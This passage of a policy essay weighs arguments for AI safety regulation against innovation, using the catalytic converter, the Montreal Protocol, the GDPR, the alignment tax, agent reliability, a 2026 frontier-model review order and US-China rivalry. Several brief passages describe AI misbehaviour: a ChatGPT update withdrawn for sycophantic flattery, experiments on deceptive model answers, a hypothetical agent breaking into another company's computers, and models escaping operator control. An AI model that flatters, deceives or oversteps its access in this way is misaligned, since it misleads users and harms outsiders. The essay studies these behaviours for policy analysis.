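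The schedule slipped repeatedly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) counts the campaign for a one-year delay as part of the industry's long history of resistance. By 1975 the country was in recession and fuel prices had soared. A news report reprinted in the Congressional Record described officials weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the survival of an industry that made up 16 percent of the national product. The technology had arrived on time, but the full standards lost political support in the first bad economic year, and Congress postponed them again. The original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took full effect only in 1980 and 1981, and Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

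At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Thomas Eagleton traced the act's 90 percent figure to government data on how far emissions had to fall to protect public health. Congress did not pass the act to make better cars, and the favourable economic account came once converters were on the road. The clearest business gains went to suppliers such as Corning, which made the converter's ceramic core. Companies that audit or test AI models could gain in the same way from an AI safety law, even if it left developers worse off.

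### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the favourite example of a safety rule that business came to support. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the company disputed the evidence but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if science proved them harmful. It also began looking for substitutes, but largely stopped looking around 1980 because further regulation looked unlikely and the substitutes cost more than CFCs.

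DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported limits on worldwide CFC production. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before, and international talks were progressing. The company said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont still refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated regions, the company announced that it would phase them out.

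James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that expected profit explains much of this. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make. Substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, but only if a law took CFCs off the market. Some European negotiators suspected at the time that American companies already had replacements waiting, but the main substitute for car air conditioning did not reach commercial production until about 1990. Profit also doesn't easily explain DuPont's refusal in March 1988 and its reversal three weeks later, since the main change in between was in the science. Most likely, the evidence convinced DuPont that limits were coming, and its lead in research then gave it a reason to want them everywhere.

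DuPont's economic case therefore came before the treaty but depended on it. In 1980, when no law was expected, the same research had looked like a waste of money. The American government's case was different. Its economists found that the benefits of limiting CFCs far exceeded the costs, and most of the benefits they counted were prevented deaths from skin cancer.

Some companies benefited from having to replace CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Raytheon, which used the chemicals to clean circuit boards, first thought it could not do without them. It then adopted a reusable cleaning agent that lowered its costs and raised average product quality. Porter and van der Linde say it would not have done so without the ban. Hydrofluorocarbons, another replacement, spare the ozone layer, which the treaty was meant to protect, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016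 to phase them down as well.

### App developers and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applied to anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, even a student with one free app. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47.2 percent.

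The apps that left hardly mattered to users, since together they had about 3.3 percent of usage. The apps that were never released are a bigger worry. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly rule would discourage only the failures, and usage of new apps would fall much less than their number. If nobody can predict success, the rule removes future successes and failures in equal proportion, and usage falls about as much as the number of apps. Janßen and colleagues found something very close to the second case. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent, and usage of each new generation fell by 45.3 percent relative to the size of the market. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that the law would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32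 percent.

The lack of a control group is a serious weakness in these numbers. The law affected developers everywhere, and apps from the EU left the store at about the same rate as apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused most of the disappearances. Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017 and then carried out its first mass removal of outdated apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, weeks before the law took effect, and Apple's store saw no comparable drop.

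The reply is persuasive about why existing apps were removed, but less convincing about the fall in new ones. In Janßen and colleagues' data, new apps on Apple's store also fell by half, which a purge by Google can't explain, though a maturing app market might. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those answers suggest that the loss was real but smaller than the headline figures. Janßen and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate of harm leaves out the value of privacy.

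### The deregulatory case

Opponents of early AI rules care most about that missing generation of products. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress to temporarily suspend certain new AI regulations. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) argues that the pause would create "breathing space for new types of algorithmic innovation to grow" while policymakers found out which problems were real. His model is the internet of the 1990s, when Congress let companies experiment without first trying to solve every hypothetical problem. By 2022 the American digital economy was producing $2.6 trillion a year, a tenth of the national total. Existing law on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI during the pause.

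The Cicero Institute's *Rejecting AI Planning* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. It says that new uses of AI come from countless experiments in laboratories, start-ups and open-source projects, so a regulator who has to define AI before seeing their results will write a rule that is "obsolete upon arrival". Only large companies can afford the lawyers to cope with such a rule, so established firms may shape the rules to keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture. Cicero wants states to act only against specific, demonstrable harms.

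The point about unseen products is strong because nobody lobbies for them and they leave no evidence. The internet comparison is weaker evidence, since nobody can observe how the American internet would have developed under a regulator. The GDPR applied to hundreds of thousands of developers, while a law such as the FRONTIER Act would apply to a handful. Such a law would affect small companies indirectly if it delayed or removed a model they build on.

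Waiting to learn before regulating also carries risks, which depend on the kind of mistake. When an app misuses data, regulators can fine its owner and write a better rule. After a catastrophe, the lesson may come too late, and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. The deregulatory argument is therefore strongest for small and reversible harms, while frontier AI bills mainly address large or irreversible ones.

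### The alignment tax

If aligning an AI system makes it more useful, much of the conflict between safety and innovation disappears. The alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Let *U* be the value of the best system a developer could build on a given budget while ignoring alignment, and *A* the value of the aligned system it could build on the same budget. The tax, as a share of *U*, is (*U* − *A*) / *U*, which is negative when the aligned system is worth more.

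Suppose an AI agent handles 100 jobs for a business, and each job done properly is worth $10. The unaligned version completes 90, but it sometimes does things nobody asked for, so an employee has to check every job at a cost of $3 each. It is worth $900 minus $300, or $600. The aligned version is more cautious and completes only 84, but the employee needs to check just 20. It is worth $840 minus $60, or $780. The alignment tax is (600 − 780) / 600, or minus 30 percent. If the jobs were too unimportant to check, the two versions would be worth $900 and $840, and the same alignment work would carry a tax of about 7 percent.

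The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, continued whatever text it received and often failed to do what the user wanted. Long Ouyang and colleagues described the remedy in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

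In the same experiment, the new models did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang's team called an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing some of the original training text back in. Researchers at Anthropic reported later in 2022 that similar training made small models worse on many tests, while their larger models did as well or better. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

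AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, has built a political argument on this history. *The Case for a Negative Alignment Tax*, a September 2024 essay by members of its staff, argued that researchers should look for methods that make systems both safer and more capable, because competition would then spread those methods rather than discourage them. Two months later, their essay *Making a Conservative Case for Alignment* urged people worried about AI to work with the incoming Republican government, arguing that keeping humans in charge of their own future is conservative in the most basic sense.

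The company's own experiments support a more modest conclusion. It trained models to represent themselves and others in more similar ways, in the hope that they would deceive less. In a test scenario, a small model's deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 percent with no measured loss of general ability. Deceptive answers fell even more in two larger models, which lost a little ability. Such small losses are encouraging for anyone who wants alignment adopted, but they don't amount to a commercial advantage.

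Training on human feedback is also an ambiguous precedent, because it teaches a system to give answers that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become overly flattering. The company had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. Such training can make a product more pleasing but less honest, so a model's popularity doesn't show that it is aligned.

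### Reliability and the market for AI agents

AE Studio's case looks strongest for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time.

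Concerns about reliability and risk seem to limit how businesses use AI agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, published in December 2025, Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in detail. They found that reliability was the top difficulty in development, and that in 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In June 2025, the consulting firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of inadequate risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value.

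Agents have become much more capable since then, so the figures may overstate the problem for the models of late 2026. They still show that businesses will pay for an agent they can leave unsupervised. But these customers, like the hospital buying a system to read scans, mostly want protection from ordinary errors. An agent that does 9,999 jobs perfectly and breaks into another company's computers on the next would look excellent in a sales trial. Better reliability and better control overlap, since both require an agent to stay within its instructions, but a developer profits from removing frequent failures long before it profits from removing rare and terrible ones.

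### What companies would do anyway

The $10 bill objection also applies to the negative alignment tax. If alignment makes a product more valuable, developers will pay for it without a law. No law required OpenAI to create InstructGPT or to withdraw the flattering update. A stronger commercial case for a safety practice therefore weakens the case for requiring it.

The best answer comes from the theory behind the Porter hypothesis. When competitors can copy a discovery, the company that paid for it keeps only part of the benefit, so companies do less research than would be best for the industry as a whole. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which a rule that forces companies to adopt new technology can leave them all better off. Alignment research fits this well. OpenAI published its method for training models with human feedback, and its competitors soon trained their own models that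 way. But such a shortfall in research is also a reason for public funding, which pays for the research directly and which companies are much less likely to oppose.

Progress in capability can also be mistaken for progress in safety. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They combined models' results on a range of capability tests into a single score, which captured about three quarters of the variation between models, and checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. Several popular tests of alignment, truthfulness and knowledge of ethics followed it closely, so a developer could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of flattery and hazardous knowledge, because they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack.

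A larger model that is more truthful is safer in that respect, but the correlation undermines the idea that anyone needed a safety programme to get there. Ren's group therefore wants safety research to concentrate on properties that do not improve as models grow. AE Studio recommends nearly the opposite, which is to look for work that improves both safety and capability. The two recommendations suit different purposes. Safety work with a negative tax will spread by itself, so a government that funds or requires it may change very little. Public money and legal duties add most where the tax is positive, which is where the pro-innovation argument is weakest.

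### Which measures the argument covers

Public funding for alignment research fits the argument best, provided the money goes to work companies would neglect. It imposes nothing on developers, and some of the results may be commercially useful.

The Toxics Release Inventory, an American programme that requires more than 20,000 factories to report their releases of some 320 chemicals, is an encouraging precedent for published safety plans and incident reports. Porter and van der Linde say that such reporting often leads companies to cut pollution voluntarily, and sometimes lowers their costs, because managers learn what they have been throwing away. A developer that has to investigate and report its agents' failures may likewise find faults that also annoy its customers. Audits could reveal such faults too if auditors examine the system as well as the paperwork.

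The argument does not apply to fixed delays. If a law holds back every finished model for sixty days, each developer loses sixty days of sales, and no invention can shorten the wait. The delay may still be worthwhile because outsiders can use the time to find dangers or prepare defences, but that is a case for reducing harm, not for improving technology. A pause has the same problem on a larger scale. Pre-release approval gives developers a reason to invent safer models or better tests if these help them get approved faster.

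An approval rule of that kind needs a standard that engineers can test against. Congress could limit hydrocarbons to 0.41 grams a mile because a laboratory could test the exhaust, and Honda could prove that its engine passed. The auditors in the Obernolte–Trahan draft have no comparable test for whether a catastrophic risk is "acceptable". Until researchers can measure that risk, a strict AI standard is likely to lead to disputes about compliance before it leads to new technology comparable to the catalytic converter.

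## The argument from national security and rivalry with China

A model's ability to break into computers is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities, because testers can set up a network with known weaknesses and see whether the model gets in. In 2026 the Trump administration, which opposes AI regulation, began arranging such tests for American frontier models, mainly for national security reasons.

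Supporters of AI safety measures use national security in two arguments that they often run together. The reliability argument is that unsafe AI weakens the country that fields it, so safety is part of winning a contest with China. It has four premises:

- The armed forces, intelligence agencies and essential services will come to depend on AI.
- AI that outsiders can steal or tamper with, or that its operators cannot control, will let them down or do them harm.
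- The proposed measure makes AI more secure or easier to control.
- Having more usable systems is worth any time the measure costs.

The threat argument is that powerful AI could itself endanger the country, so the government must test it before release. It needs different premises:

- Frontier models can do serious damage, either in the wrong hands or by acting on their own.
- Much of the damage would fall on outsiders, so developers have too little reason to prevent it.
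- Government testers can find dangers that developers would miss or keep quiet about, partly because they have secret knowledge of how adversaries attack.
- Someone can act on a bad result in time.

The reliability argument is opportunity-focused. It resembles the case for a negative alignment tax, except that the customer is the military. It also has the same weakness, because an army that wants controllable AI can refuse to buy any other kind without a law that covers everyone. The threat argument is safety-focused. It directly addresses harm to strangers, which the trust argument could not, but it gives no reason to expect growth. It also doesn't depend on rivalry with China, since criminals can use a model to attack a hospital too.

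The two arguments can support opposite policies. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, the reliability argument supports putting it into service quickly, while the threat argument supports holding it back.

### The renamed institute and the AI Action Plan

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested AI models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name a few months earlier. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

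Much of the work continued. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took this as a sign of bipartisan support for the institute's core mission. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Still, a testing body created under President Biden had survived a change of government, which is one condition of political viability.

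But the new mission was narrower. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the Commerce Department's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They did not include an AI system escaping its operators' control. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to justify work on dangers that no model has yet shown. CAISI was also given a task that a safety institute would be unlikely to choose, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

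The reliability argument appeared more fully in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It therefore called for government funding of research into interpretability (how models work internally), control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and robustness against attack. It assigned this research to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) agreed that unpredictability in defence systems was "unacceptable".

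Elsewhere, the plan makes the threat argument. It predicts that the risks in American frontier models will preview what adversaries will soon possess, and calls for CAISI to evaluate whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the section on these risks first among the plan's promising parts, but warns that the plan's value will depend on what agencies do with it.

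These passages gave safety researchers grounds to seek federal money and gave government testers a mandate, but they placed no safety duties on AI developers. The strictest biosecurity proposal applied to federally funded research institutions, which would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan called for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. For AI companies, it called for removing regulation, and it told agencies to consider limiting AI funds for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective.

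### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Banks, hospitals and utilities could use it to repair their systems, but according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), attackers could use it to freeze payments or take hospitals offline. The release helped persuade the Trump administration that it needed an executive order on frontier models. The legal commentary site Mondaq called the resulting order a "notable departure" for an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day.

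A draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly helped to persuade him to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition once the review was cut to 30 days, and Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Rivalry with China thus became the argument for shortening a review that had been justified by the threat from Mythos.

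The order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a procedure with several steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable of cyberattack a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this threshold are classified.
- A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
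- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of essential services.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order also created a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of essential services could find and fix software flaws.

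The order's threshold measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape its operators, would not qualify unless it also had strong cyber abilities. The order does not require developers to fix the problems testers find, and it has no rule for what happens if the two sides still disagree on day 30. The Brennan Center also doubted that the agencies could do the work. The federal cybersecurity agency, which shares responsibility for the tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

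The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. An article on Just Security, a site about national security law, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required licences anyway without authority from an existing or new statute.

### How the review has worked

Ten days after Trump signed the order, before the classified testing process was in place, the administration used its power over exports to stop a release. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. If the safeguards blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead (Paul Weiss, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable 5, and the public lost access too. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the department of a loophole in the models' restrictions.

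Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such a programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

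OpenAI's own account supports them on the main point, since the company changed its launch because officials asked. The government's motives towards Anthropic are harder to judge because the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with the company. Anthropic had refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration's allies denied that this dispute had influenced the export order. By November Anthropic was offering a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

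Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but showed it only to a selected group of companies. More than 25 organisations from left and right then asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that secrecy favours the biggest developers. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview and couldn't prepare for rules they hadn't seen. The White House still had not published the framework in September, when CBS News reported on it, or in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

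This secrecy makes the review nearly impossible to evaluate. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and judge which models meet it. It proposes that independent research centres which already hold defence contracts should check the assessments, and that NIST should publish the criteria for trusted partners. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. But that is not a reason to keep the procedure or the criteria for partners secret.

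The threat argument was very effective at gaining power for the government. It brought an administration that rejected licensing close to pre-release approval, one of the heaviest measures, without anyone showing that approval would help AI companies grow. But this power rests on executive discretion, and the same president or the next one could stop using it at any time. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made case by case without clear rules, nearly the opposite of the predictability that supporters of pro-innovation regulation promise. Obernolte and Trahan welcomed the order in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) but argued that a framework has to survive changes of president and Congress.

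Opponents of the review also cited China, so a safety advocate who uses the rivalry to justify testing should expect others to use it against testing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that pre-release vetting could give Washington leverage over what models are allowed to say, similar to the Chinese government's power to veto the AI products its citizens use.

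### Whether voters would give up the lead

In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead over China. Most chose the rules, even if these meant potentially ceding the lead, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the company had asked 2,299 voters about rules that made American companies less competitive globally, and a majority had also chosen stricter rules.

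Most voters in the same 2025 survey also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress in AI. Fear of the technology may help explain why they put safety first when they had to choose. In February 2026 Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters how AI would affect their lives over the next five years, and 70 percent expected their lives to be somewhat or very different. Of those, 43 percent expected the change to be negative and 25 percent positive.

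The results suggest that advocates can win majority support for a safety measure without presenting it as a way to beat China. They are weaker evidence about any particular bill, because "stricter rules" is as vague as "guardrails" in the Quinnipiac poll. The question also described losing the lead only as a possibility, while opponents in a real campaign would call it a certainty and describe the consequences.

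### When restraint looks like surrender

Even where rivalry language helps a modest safety measure, it may make larger ones harder to adopt. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made this objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), arguing that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it can start one and crowd out discussion of how to share the technology's benefits. People in a race have reason to skimp on safety and to resist calls to slow down, because slowing down seems like losing.

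An example with invented numbers shows how the language could change a decision. Suppose a government values finishing first at 100 and a disaster at zero. If it rushes, it will certainly finish first but has a 20 percent risk of disaster, so rushing has an expected value of 80. If it is careful, it avoids causing a disaster but has only an even chance of finishing first.

The better choice depends on the value of finishing second. If finishing second is worth 70, perhaps because the rival would be a tolerable leader, being careful is worth 85 and is the better choice. If finishing second is worth only 20, being careful is worth 60, and the government should rush. Describing second place as a national catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for rushing, even though the risk of disaster is the same in both cases.

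The objection holds only if the description is wrong. If a Chinese lead would be nearly catastrophic, the value of 20 is accurate, and a government would be wrong to ignore it. But a politician who wants money for AI has good reason to overstate the danger of coming second, and voters and rival governments can't easily check the claim.

The Action Plan's treatment of international rules fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern. The plan says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or come under Chinese companies' influence, and it tells American diplomats to push for governance that favours innovation. Obernolte and Trahan likewise wrote that the United States should not let other nations set the standards. They meant this as a reason to pass safety rules, but it also presents international rule-making as a contest between countries.

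### Export controls and verified agreements

One reply is to slow China down so that the United States can be cautious without falling behind. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Action Plan called for tighter enforcement, including chip features that reveal location, more inspections abroad, and controls on parts of chipmaking machines that existing rules did not cover. It also recommended that allies adopt the same restrictions so that their companies would not replace American suppliers.

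In the example, suppose that export controls raise a careful country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent. Even if second place is worth only 20, being careful is now worth 84, slightly more than rushing. A lead can give developers time for safety work, as long as someone chooses to use it that way. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and a company that is eight months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor has little time to spare. A wide lead therefore strengthens the case for a domestic rule that binds all the American developers at once, but doesn't replace such a rule.

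Export controls also strain diplomatic relations with China. Chinese leaders may take them as proof that the United States wants permanent dominance, and put more effort into making their own chips. If they succeed, the American lead shrinks and Washington loses a means of influence.

The other reply is an agreement under which both countries accept limits. Finishing second would then be less frightening, because the winner would have to observe the same limits. If the agreement raised the value of finishing second from 20 to 70, being careful would again be the better choice, even if the same country was still ahead. But either side could gain by cheating, so each needs a way to check that the other is complying.

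Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to verify that developers follow agreed rules on training AI models. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. They would also need to track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a hidden data centre. Chips that report their location would help with this, so the technology that the Action Plan proposed for export controls could also help verify an agreement. The United States and China have no such inspection system yet, and each government would worry that inspectors might steal its secrets.

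The meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping in autumn 2026 show that the United States and China can discuss joint limits on AI while remaining rivals. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Six months earlier, Trump had postponed a voluntary test of American models to protect the United States' lead over China.

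The two governments put very little of this in writing. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The meetings are good evidence that the two countries can negotiate while competing, but they don't yet show that either government would accept a limit that slowed its own developers.

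### Which measures the argument covers

The arguments from security and rivalry work best for measures that protect American systems or weaken an adversary's. Stronger security at AI companies is the easiest measure to justify this way, because a rival that steals a model gets the benefit of American research without paying for it. The reliability argument supports research on control and interpretability, and the threat argument supports government testing for cyber and weapons-related abilities. Export controls follow directly from the wish to stay ahead.

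Incident reports should be fairly easy to defend on national security grounds, at least when they concern hacking. Published safety plans are among the cheapest measures for developers, but they are harder to defend because officials who treat AI as a military secret tend to prefer confidential reports. Outside audits can work if the auditors have security clearances, but then the public has to trust findings it can't read.

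The rivalry argument gives the least support to a unilateral slowdown, though one may still be right if the danger is great enough or the lead is long enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A country eight months ahead could do that once or twice and still be ahead. An open-ended pause would use up any lead unless China paused too, so its supporters would have to argue either that the danger is worse than losing the lead or that China would agree to stop. The more they have relied on fear of China to pass smaller measures, the harder both arguments will be to make.

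## The argument for one national rulebook

AI developers that dislike a safety duty may still accept it if the same law spares them from having to follow a different law in every state, which they might dislike more. Under the proposed bargain, developers would take on federal safety duties and Congress would override the states' own rules on the same subject. Supporters say this would give businesses certainty. In their article for Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan promised companies "the clarity they need to invest and build responsibly".

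The argument for one national rulebook is a claim about growth. It requires state laws to differ in ways that cost money, and the federal law to replace them at a lower total cost. It can hold even if customers don't care about safety and engineers invent nothing.

### When one rule is cheaper than many

Suppose a developer would spend $10 million on a safety programme that covers everything the state laws have in common, and another $2 million per law on requirements unique to it. Complying with *n* state laws then costs 10 + 2*n* million dollars. If a stricter federal law that replaced them all would cost $20 million, the two options cost the same when there are five state laws. With three, the developer pays $16 million and would rather keep the state laws, but with ten it pays $30 million and would prefer the federal law, even though it is stricter.

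Much of the bargain's value therefore comes from avoiding laws that states have not yet passed. If the developer thinks the number of state laws is equally likely to stay at three or reach 20, it expects to pay $33 million, and the federal law looks cheap. Each new state law also gives more bargaining power to anyone in Washington who is asking companies to accept a strict federal law.

However, a frontier developer may not need a separate programme for each state, because it usually trains a model for the whole country and can publish a single safety plan. If meeting the strictest state's rules costs $18 million and satisfies every other state too, the developer pays $18 million whether three states have laws or thirty, and the $20 million federal law saves it nothing. The case for a single rule is strong when state laws conflict, as they would if one state required developers to publish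 a test result and another required them to keep it secret. It is weaker when states ask for similar plans and reports on different deadlines, as California, New York and Illinois mostly do.

The companies that frontier bills cover are also very large. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves most of its duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and taken in more than $50 million. Complying with twenty state laws at $2 million each would add 4 percent to the smallest of those budgets. Developers that large probably worry less about paperwork than about a state delaying a release or demanding changes to a model.

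### What a federal floor offers

Politicians use "national standard" to mean either a federal floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed, or full preemption, which stops states from adding their own rules on the same subject.

If the $20 million federal law is only a floor, and ten states go on adding $2 million each, the developer pays $40 million, $10 million more than under the state laws alone. The floor saves it money only if at least six of the ten states drop their own rules in response. That could happen, since a state legislature may see less need to act once Congress has. But the developer wanted certainty, and it can't count on the states doing this. Full preemption keeps the cost at $20 million no matter how many states would have acted.

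A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, so companies have little reason to give up anything in exchange for one. Its supporters have to persuade people that it prevents harm or that it costs companies little. Developers would save the most if Congress preempted state laws and imposed no federal duties, so safety advocates who accept preemption in exchange for federal duties need both to be in the same law and to take effect together.

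### California and the carmakers

Congress struck a bargain of this kind with carmakers in the 1960s. Smog in Los Angeles had led California to regulate car exhaust before the federal government did, with controls required on new cars from the 1966 model year. The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 then let the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare set national limits. The department issued the first limits in March 1966, basing them on California's and applying them to 1968 models.

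The 1965 act did not expressly stop states from going further, and other states were considering rules. Carmakers had resisted federal regulation, but they now told Congress that mass production required a single national standard. The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that the industry came to accept federal law because inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws would have been worse for it.

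The Air Quality Act of 1967 gave the carmakers most of what they wanted by barring states from setting emission standards for new cars. It made an exception for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, won the exception in the Senate. John Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, where the big carmakers had their headquarters, weakened it in a House committee, but California's representatives restored it on the House floor. California could keep stricter standards with a federal waiver, which officials had to grant unless they found that the state did not need the stricter standards.

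Carmakers got two sets of rules instead of a possible fifty. A federal appeals court wrote in 1979 that they had faced the prospect of an "anarchic patchwork". California kept its power to set stricter standards before the national government did, and the national limits still protected people elsewhere. The other states gave up the most power, although in 1977 Congress allowed them to adopt California's standards. In the earlier example, an exception for one state would raise the developer's cost from $20 million to $22 million, a small price for letting one state try stricter rules.

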